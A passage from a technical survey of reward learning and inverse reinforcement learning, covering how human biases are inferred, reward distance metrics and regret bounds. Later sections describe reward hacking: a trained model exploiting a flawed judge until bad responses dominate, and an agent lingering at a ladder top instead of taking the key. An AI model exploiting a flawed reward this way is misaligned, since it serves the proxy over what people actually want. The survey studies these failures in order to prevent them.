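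Evans and colleagues then gave their algorithm three lunch choices by the same person, who had doughnuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. A softmax model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone trying to avoid doughnuts. This probability is higher if the observer initially assumes that very noisy choices are unlikely.

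This is weak evidence from three lunches, and human judges were no more certain. Of 50 people who saw the same lunches, 54% (±7 points) thought the person preferred the café, which is consistent with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen the person choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for a later lapse. Others, who didn't know the person's history or what the person knew, more often suggested false beliefs, for example that the person didn't realise a nearer doughnut shop was open.

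The algorithm learned the strength of the temptation from the data, but Evans and colleagues supplied the list of possible failings. They also decided that the undiscounted total is what the person really prefers. Someone who thought momentary wants should count could conclude from the same fitted model that the person got what they wanted at every lunch. The human judges can't settle which view is right, because they may share the researchers' assumption. The researchers call for a better standard than human judgement.

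### Learning how people plan

A list of human errors written by hand will leave out those that nobody has thought of. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who explains this with hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

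Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, meaning the process that turns a reward into behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption still allows Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped explanation. To exclude it, they tried adding one of two further assumptions: that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

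Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. After training it, they could hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matched the observed one. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations, then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

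The demonstrators were simulated too. They crossed grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Some gave in to temptation or took detours to avoid it, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some over- or underestimated the risk of slipping. With the optimal planner and a noisy version of each, there were 12 in all. The researchers then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned, as a share of the maximum:

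| Model of the demonstrator | Reward earned, average over 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator's moves predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planners | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational planners | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
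| The same without that starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network was an inaccurate planner. The exact calculation beat both successful learned planners on the optimal demonstrator and on all five that were biased but not noisy, even though it contained no model of their biases. It did badly overall only because it failed on some of the noisy demonstrators. An observer can also do well on this task by working out where the best square is, without knowing much else.

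The last column matters most for learning values. Without the near-optimal starting point, the method predicted the demonstrator's moves better than any other, but its inferred rewards earned the same 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that they contained almost no information about what anyone wanted. The exact calculation inferred the best reward but made the worst predictions. Several moves are often equally good, which makes the exact move hard to predict. A researcher who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the worst one for inferring the reward.

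### Models of limited minds

Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need a middle ground between learning human biases purely from data and having them written in by hand. Several models from 2025 and 2026 take this approach. The form of a limitation comes from cognitive science, and its strength in a particular person is estimated from data.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers biases in drivers' attention from how they drive. In its model, a driver plans with only some of the objects on the road, weighing how much each object improves the plan against the effort of attending to it. Habits also affect what the driver attends to, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice. From the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered habits about traffic cones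 well but those about parked cars less well, because the penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times that for hitting a cone, and so most drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits are. In ten scenes from real traffic recordings, the method recovered simulated drivers' habits from 12 minutes of driving each.

The researchers knew the reward, the road and the list of possible habits. They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who ignored ice by assuming that the driver liked it. They gave the method the true reward and let it add a bonus for ice, change the discount factor and add noise. The best fit was still too erratic, and it mostly crossed one patch of ice, whereas the driver had crossed two patches about equally often. When the possible rewards are this restricted, a mistake can't always be explained as a preference, and a poor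 fit can be a sign that the behavioural model is wrong.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people with limited memory. A simulated person looks at an object in one room of a maze and then has to walk to the matching exit, but may forget the object at each step. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they look at the object for longer. With a 70% chance, they sometimes go back to check. Someone who always forgets doesn't look at the object and picks an exit at random. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that this person didn't care which exit they took.

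Zhu and colleagues' method estimated the chance of forgetting to within about 0.01 after 100 steps. An assistant using these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful people where to go. Here too, the researchers knew the maze, the reward and the form of the forgetting.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of real people. In one game, 52 people crossed a busy road, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a highway. The model contains several planners that share one reward but look different numbers of steps ahead, and a further component estimates how much each planner contributes in each situation. The researchers fixed the possible planning depths in advance, for example at 2, 3, 5 and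 10 steps for crossing the road.

They also fixed the potential-shaping term at zero. For someone who counts only the next h steps of reward, shaping adds γʰΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the total. The last state depends on what the person does, so shaping changes the behaviour of short-sighted people, as it does near a deadline. Limited foresight could therefore help identify a reward, as a deadline can, but only if the observer knew how far ahead the person looked and the person ignored all later reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues' planners also use a learned estimate of the value beyond their horizon, which weakens this evidence.

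Their model correctly predicted 65% of pedestrians' actions and 72% of drivers' actions in games that were not used to train it. AIRL, the earlier method that assumes unlimited foresight, predicted 55% and 63%. A plain imitation model, which infers no reward, did better than both, with 69% and 79%. The rewards inferred by their model and AIRL were similar, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, but this agreement does not show that either reward is correct.

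The researchers divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation. The inferred reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, but participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. Under the model, much of the waiting comes from how people plan, not from a liking for standing still. That seems right, since the game rewards people for crossing quickly, but the conclusion depends on assuming that one reward applies at every planning depth.

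### Separating beliefs from wants

Limited attention and limited memory both give people false beliefs about the world. Economists have studied the general problem, in which the observer knows neither what people want nor what they believe. If someone in the two-room house never leaves A, they may prefer A or believe that the door is locked. Rawat and Rust show that an observer can't distinguish these explanations from behaviour in one environment, because there are too many unknowns. In this house the unknowns are four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads and the discount factor, but the observer sees only two independent probabilities.

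Economists therefore usually fix either the beliefs or the rewards and estimate the other. Most assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and estimate the rewards. For the tennis players mentioned earlier, researchers instead fixed the reward to estimate beliefs. Either assumption may be reasonable in a particular case, but we can't tell from the choice behaviour which one to make.

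Some tasks make the inference easier. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, where two kinds of mistake are possible. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. At exactly 20%, treating and not treating must seem equally good to the doctor, who therefore considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, any ratio would fit the doctor's choices. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, uncertain decisions can reveal the exact trade-off even when the decision-maker isn't optimal. To infer the doctor's ratio, the observer also has to know how likely each patient was to have the disease, or how likely the doctor thought it was.

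### Predicting almost any choice

Each of these models covers one or two limitations in one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model, Centaur, on data from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They converted the experiments into text and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses.

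For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices they made. The specialised models that psychologists had built for each kind of experiment averaged about 57%, and Centaur outperformed them in all but one. It also predicted people's choices when the researchers changed a task's story or number of options, and in logic problems, which it had not been trained on.

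Centaur can also help researchers find out how people decide. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simpler theory did not, and used them to build a short formula that predicted participants' choices as well as Centaur did. In this formula, people partly count the positive ratings and partly follow the most reliable expert.

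This is progress in describing behaviour, but it doesn't show which choices are mistakes. Counting ratings might be a mistake for someone who wants the best product, or a sensible shortcut for someone who wants to decide quickly. A model trained on the dieter's lunches would correctly predict that she will take the muffin again, whether or not she wants it.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by Pirolli and others, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar concerns about treating good predictions as a theory of the mind. Even if Centaur does work like a human mind, someone would still have to decide which of its parts represent wants and which represent errors.

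Centaur's data includes many experiments in which participants play games to collect points, and it could contribute more if researchers assumed that participants wanted those points. The games would then be tasks with known rewards, which Shah and colleagues' most successful method needed. Researchers could learn typical human errors from the games and look for the same errors elsewhere. This would also require people to make the same errors in everyday life as in laboratory games, and they may not. Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite research showing that measures from laboratory tasks often correlate only weakly with questionnaires and change from one session to the next.

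### What language models expect of people

Ordinary language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about why people do things, including why they make mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions. The predictions were closer to rational choice than to what people did. When the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, however, their answers closely matched those of human judges, who also tend to treat other people as rational.

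The judges in Evans and colleagues' study did allow for temptation, so people may treat others as rational by default and make exceptions for familiar failings. If language models have learned the same habits, they contain some of the assumptions that people use to understand one another. Centaur's training on choices doesn't directly provide these assumptions. They would be useful for interpreting behaviour, but a machine that relied on them would also repeat people's misjudgements.

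The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran classic experiments on newer ones and found that larger and more advanced models respond more like humans when a task concerns preferences, but often respond rationally when it concerns beliefs. However, these experiments measured the models' own choices. A model could choose rationally while predicting human errors well, or the reverse.

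### Can people point out their own mistakes?

The person may be the simplest source of the missing information. The student can say that they expected the paper to take two weeks, and the dieter can say that she wishes she had taken the soup. Statements like these could replace the known rewards in Shah and colleagues' method. An observer who trusts what the dieter says about some lunches can learn how she goes wrong and correct for it at other lunches.

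The closest evidence in Kim, Jeong and colleagues' study is weak. Pedestrians who reported more anxiety varied their planning depth less (correlation −0.30), but the correlation fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people played. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when there was a car ahead (correlation 0.42 after the same correction), but that measure of depth varied a lot between training runs of the same model. The questionnaires also ask about general tendencies, and a person can know that they are impulsive without knowing which of their moves were impulsive.

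In a better test, researchers would again assign payment rules at random and hide them from the learning algorithm, but after each round they would ask participants which particular moves they would take back. They should ask before revealing the result, since people may otherwise regret sound decisions that turned out badly. One version of the algorithm would learn from the moves alone, another from the moves and the answers, and a third from the moves and the same answers randomly shuffled between moves. If only the real answers brought the inferred reward closer to the payment rule, and the improvement carried over to a different game, people's statements would be supplying some of the information that behaviour lacks.

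Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest using time pressure to test their measure of foresight. The same experiment could check whether a model separates errors from preferences. Less time should make people plan less far ahead, but it doesn't change the game's rewards. A model that separates the two correctly should therefore infer shallower planning and the same reward. If the inferred reward also changes, the model is treating some of the errors as preferences.

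Researchers can't use payments to check the dieter's answer, because no outsider knows what her lunch is worth to her. They could offer her the chance to pay in the morning to have the muffins removed before lunch, which is like taking the long route round the doughnut shop. If she accepts, her action matches what she said. But if she then pays at noon to have the muffins brought back, someone still has to decide which payment was the mistake.

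## Does a small learning error mean a small loss when the reward is optimised?

A finite-sample guarantee limits the error the theorist chose to measure. Metelli and colleagues chose the gap between two sets of rewards, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour chose the divergence between two policies. For alignment, such a bound helps only if it also limits regret. Often it doesn't, because optimisation changes which situations come up. A learned reward can be accurate in the situations where people tested it but wrong in those a machine reaches by maximising it.

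### Distances that mislead

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that Euclidean distance, the obvious way to compare two rewards, can be large when the rewards agree and tiny when they are opposed. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the rewards over all states and actions.

In the two-room house, let R be the true reward, which is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. R and 100R rank all policies in the same order even though they are 140 apart, while 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.028 apart but rank them in opposite orders.

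Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that avoid both problems. The previous sections used one of them. The version that is easiest to compute has three steps:

1. Pick any policy, such as choosing at random, and compute its value V(s) in each state under the reward. Then replace each reward with the average over next states of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).
2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero everywhere.
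3. Take the ordinary distance between the two results. Halving it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

The averaging in the first step removes next-state redistribution, which by definition does not change the average. The V terms remove potential shaping, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, so the changes cancel. The second step removes differences in scale.

Under the true reward in the two rooms, the random policy is worth 4.5 in A and 5.5 in B. The first step gives −0.45 for staying in A, 0.45 for moving to B, 0.45 for staying in B and −0.45 for leaving B. Under the shaped reward from the first section, which gives 9 for entering B and −9 for leaving it, the random policy is worth 4.5 in A and −4.5 in B. The first step then gives the same four numbers, so the distance between the two rewards is zero.

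| Pair of rewards | Ordinary distance | STARC distance | How they rank policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and 100R | 140 | 0 | The same |
| R and the shaped reward | 13.5 | 0 | The same |
| 0.01R and −0.01R | 0.028 | 1 | In reverse |
| R and R with −100 for leaving B | 101 | 0.66 | Same best policy, different order below it |

### What the STARC distance guarantees

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the values of a policy under rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose a machine switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under R₁ is limited:

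J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance(R₁, R₂)

The constant U doesn't depend on the rewards or the policies. A lower bound of the same form also holds, with a smaller constant L: for any two rewards, some switch of policy that doesn't lower the return under R₂ loses at least that much under R₁. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with the STARC distances up to constant factors, so there is little room for a better one.

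The last row of the table shows what "worst-case" means here. The altered reward has the right best policy, but it also rates never leaving A at least as highly as moving back and forth. With that switch, the person loses 4.7 out of a possible 9. The distance of 0.66 reflects switches like this one, which matter if the machine can't find or use the best policy.

The distance also depends on the environment. In the altered house, where the two actions in A have swapped effects, the distance between the shaped reward written on actions and the true reward is 0.91 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues advise computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the machine will act, which requires knowing those dynamics in advance.

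They compared 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The version above had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure that ignores the dynamics. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates put five rewards in the expected order but were much too large. Two equivalent rewards, whose distance should have been 0, had an estimated distance of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2.

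A person's true reward is unknown, so nobody can compute its distance from a learned reward. The STARC distances are therefore useful mainly as the error a theorem should bound, but most finite-sample theorems bound a different quantity.

### Accurate on the data and harmful when optimised

Developers usually check a learned reward on examples they kept out of training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* is about the weakness of this check. The paper is listed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a programme that aims to give reward learning methods a mathematical basis.

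*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. Developers often train a language model against a cheap judge, such as another model that scores its responses, because expert review costs too much. Suppose the untrained model gives a good response 99.9% of the time and one of many bad responses the other 0.1%. The true reward is 0 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. The judge correctly gives good responses 0 but gives bad ones +1. On the untrained model's own responses, the judge's average squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, so it appears accurate.

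Training then multiplies the probability of each response by exp(judge's score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here λ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the untrained model, and it plays the same role as the temperature of a softmax expert. The judge never changes, but the outcome depends heavily on λ:

| Penalty weight λ | Bad responses after training | Coverage factor | Regret | Bound on regret |
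|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 7.3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 129 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 957 | 1.6 | 19 |

(Regret here includes the penalty, so it can exceed 1.) The last column comes from a theorem that Dandapanthula and colleagues prove for any learned reward and any source of labelled examples:

regret ≤ (1/2λ) × coverage factor × error on the labelled examples

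The error is the variance of the difference between the true and learned rewards. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability in the labelled examples, where training can use any mixture of the learned and true rewards. The bound is loose, but it separates the error the developers measured, which stays at 0.004, from the effect of optimisation. Regret is high despite a low error when the learned reward is wrong on rare responses and the optimiser is strong enough to make them common.

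Labelling more of the model's ordinary responses is a slow remedy. Suppose there are 100 different bad responses, and an expert's label corrects the judge only on the response the expert saw. Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove that, at λ = 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that most of the trained model's responses are still bad even after 71,000 labels. They instead draw examples from a distribution that gives extra weight to responses that would be likely under some plausible correction of the judge. About 1,500 labels are then enough to correct every error with 95% confidence. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge, which they admit developers usually can't verify.

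A more cautious use of the reward can also reduce the coverage needed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest learned reward, with a pessimistic one, which allows for uncertainty in the estimates but is harder to implement. The greedy policy's bound depends on how well the data cover every response it might pick, while the pessimistic policy's bound depends only on how well they cover the best responses. Suppose the reference model gives the best response one time in 20, and the greedy policy might pick a bad response that the reference model gives only once in 10,000. The coverage figure is then 20 for the pessimistic policy and at least 10,000 for the greedy one.

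### How much does staying close to a known policy help?

The penalty in the last example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard choice for language models. It lets a response's probability grow exponentially with its learned reward, so a bad response can go from rare to dominant. A penalty based on the χ² divergence, which squares the change in relative probability, lets the probability grow only linearly with the reward. With a χ² penalty of the same weight, 0.1, bad responses rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, instead of to 96%.

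*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that maximising a learned reward with a χ² penalty improves the true reward, provided the two are correlated on the reference policy's behaviour. The judge above doesn't meet this condition, because it makes only one distinction and gets it backwards, so the penalty could only limit the loss of true reward. The paper applies the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, not to its choices in each state separately, because small changes in those choices can add up to large changes in which states it reaches. In tests on environments where machines were known to exploit flawed rewards, this gave a higher true reward in every case, and the χ² version was less sensitive to the penalty's weight.

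The same restraint limits good behaviour. An outstanding response that the untrained model gives 0.1% of the time would also rise only to 0.6%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes more generally that staying close to a weak reference policy limits how well the machine can do, while a lighter penalty lets it exploit the reward's errors. A penalty therefore works best where people already have a policy that does the job fairly well, and is least useful for a system meant to go far beyond what people can demonstrate.

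### Rewards that treat means as ends

The judge's errors were on rare responses that nobody had labelled, but a learned reward can lead to the worst possible outcome even when it fits unlimited data perfectly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a person who chooses some things only because they lead to others. For example, someone who eats vegetables for their health may dislike the taste. An assistant that concludes they like vegetables will cook more of them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

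Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0. When the machine tries to leave, it succeeds one time in 15 and reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of 20 and leads straight back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues score policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

The best policy always moves on. For every 17 steps, it spends 15 in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal, for an average of (20 − 1)/17 = 1.12. The worst policy goes to the stepping stone and stays there, for an average of −1.

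The stepping stone is unpleasant, but it is a good place to be because the goal comes next. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the stepping stone is worth 16.8 and the goal 18.9. Suppose the learned reward is mostly the true reward but includes a share c of these values:

| Share of value in the learned reward | Learned reward for the stepping stone | Learned average for moving on | Learned average for staying on the stone | What the machine does | True average |
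|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 1.12 | −1 | Moves on | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.78 | Moves on | 1.12 |
| 15% | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.66 | Stays on the stone | −1 |

The switch happens at about 12.6%. It happens at about 0.12% if the goal is worth 2,000 and leaving the common state succeeds only once in 1,500 tries. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

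This is consistent with the theorem that potential shaping is harmless, because shaping also subtracts the value of each state the machine leaves. Here nothing is subtracted, so the machine receives the value of the stepping stone again at every step it stays there.

Comparisons between short clips can produce this mistake if people give credit for where a clip ends, because the usual learning method assumes that people count only the rewards inside the clip. Marklund and colleagues consider comparisons between single steps that start in the same state. If people judge by true values and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This learned reward predicts the comparisons perfectly, so testing it on more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal a problem. In the three-state example, a machine that maximises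 the learned reward stays on the stepping stone whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

The theorems about misalignment cover only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too strict for real systems. They think the danger arises when people can't often return to the states they most want but can easily linger in states that are useful but unpleasant. Ibarz and colleagues published experiments in 2018 in which a program playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the program stopped there and never took the key.

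### Reading one guarantee clause by clause

The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes most of its assumptions visible. This is the method that uses a convention to pick one reward from those that fit. For n recorded steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

error ≲ √(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × [ε + √(d₁/n) + √(d₂/(pn))]

| Part of the bound | What it measures | What has to hold | Does more data help? |
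|---|---|---|---|
| The error | Typical difference between the estimated reward and the target, averaged over the recorded behaviour | The machine will meet a similar mix of situations | Yes, down to a floor |
| The target | The reward that fits the expert's policy and the convention | The expert is a maximum-entropy expert with known λ, and the convention is true of them | No |
| C₁ and C₂ | How much more often certain actions and states arise under the convention's reference policy than in the record | The record covers them | No |
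| 1/(1 − γ) | How far ahead errors carry | The discount factor is right | No |
| ε | How far the class of functions falls short of the values it has to represent | The class is rich enough | No |
| √(d₁/n) | Sampling error in the values, for a class of complexity d₁ | The samples are independent or nearly so | Yes |
| √(d₂/(pn)) | Sampling error in the policy, where p is the smallest probability of any action | The expert sometimes tries every action | Yes |

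Suppose C₁, C₂, d₁ and d₂ are all 10, γ is 0.9, p is 0.01 and ε is 0.001. With 10,000 recorded steps, the formula gives 35, which is useless if rewards lie between −1 and 1. It gives 3.6 with a million steps and 0.45 with 100 million. More data cannot bring the result below 0.1, because the factor in front multiplies ε by 100.

The more serious errors are in the choice of target, which the formula doesn't cover. In the two-room house, the convention "staying has reward 0" picks the shaped reward. With enough data and a rich enough class, the error in learning this reward shrinks to zero, but a machine that maximises it in the altered house still has a regret of 9. The bound assumes fixed dynamics, so it doesn't apply when the house is altered.

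The target also includes the behavioural model. The paper notes that any expert who has some chance of taking each action behaves exactly like a maximum-entropy expert for some reward, so the data can't show that the model is wrong.

Even with the right target, the left-hand side is an average over recorded behaviour, so it may not limit regret. An action that makes up one step in 10,000 can have an error of 1 and add only 0.01 to the typical error. A machine that takes this action at every step overestimates its total reward by 10 when γ is 0.9. If every action in every state makes up at least 1% of the record, a typical error of 0.01 means that no single error exceeds 0.1. The regret of the machine's best policy is then at most 2, by the calculation used for missing features in the section on matching the expert. So a small average error again guarantees small regret only if the record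 covers whatever the optimiser might choose.

### When can a machine learn to choose well?

Bounds like this one depend on a particular method. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when any method could work. In their model, each response to a prompt is either good or bad, and a reference model gives a good one with at least some fixed probability. The learner sees prompts, each with k correctly labelled responses. It then has to pick a good response to a new prompt from k new ones.

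The learner also knows a class of possible rewards that contains the true one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible, with any desired accuracy and confidence, if and only if a number they call the alignment dimension is finite. It is defined using lists of pairs, where each pair is made up of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose that, for every way of choosing one response from each pair in a list, some reward in the class makes all the chosen responses good and all the others bad. Seeing some of the choices then reveals nothing about the rest. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest such list.

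Their method learns to tell which of two responses is good when exactly one is, without estimating a reward. It then runs a tournament among the k candidates. If it judges every pair of one good and one bad response correctly, each good response beats every bad one and a bad response can beat only other bad ones, so a good response wins. For an error rate of 5%, a 5% chance of failure and a reference model that gives a good response 20% of the time, the theorem requires 19 candidates. With an alignment dimension of 10, it also requires on the order of 94,000 labelled prompts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the reference model gives a good response only once in 1,000 tries, these figures rise to about 3,700 candidates and 3.5 billion prompts.

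Choosing well can be much easier than learning the reward. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second is good for some prompts and bad for others, with no pattern. The reward on new prompts then cannot be learned from any amount of data. But the alignment dimension is 0, and a learner needs no data to choose well. It can pick the first response whenever that is among the candidates, and otherwise pick the second, which must then be good. A learner that first fits a reward to its data and then maximises it can fail here, because its reward may rate the second response as good on every unseen prompt and still fit the data.

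In another example, Hanneke and colleagues show that no learner can succeed if it chooses a good-or-bad reward before seeing the new candidates, even though the alignment dimension is again 0. They leave open whether a reward with more than two levels would work. A pessimistic learner, which accepts only responses that are good under every remaining reward, can also fail, because there may be no such responses even when the alignment dimension is 1.

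These results assume much of what inverse reinforcement learning has to establish. The labels are always correct, so there is no behavioural model to get wrong, and new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. The learner also selects only from the reference model's own responses. This removes the coverage problem in the judge's example, because optimisation can't make the learner produce anything the reference model would not. It also means the learner can't do better than the best response the reference model offers.
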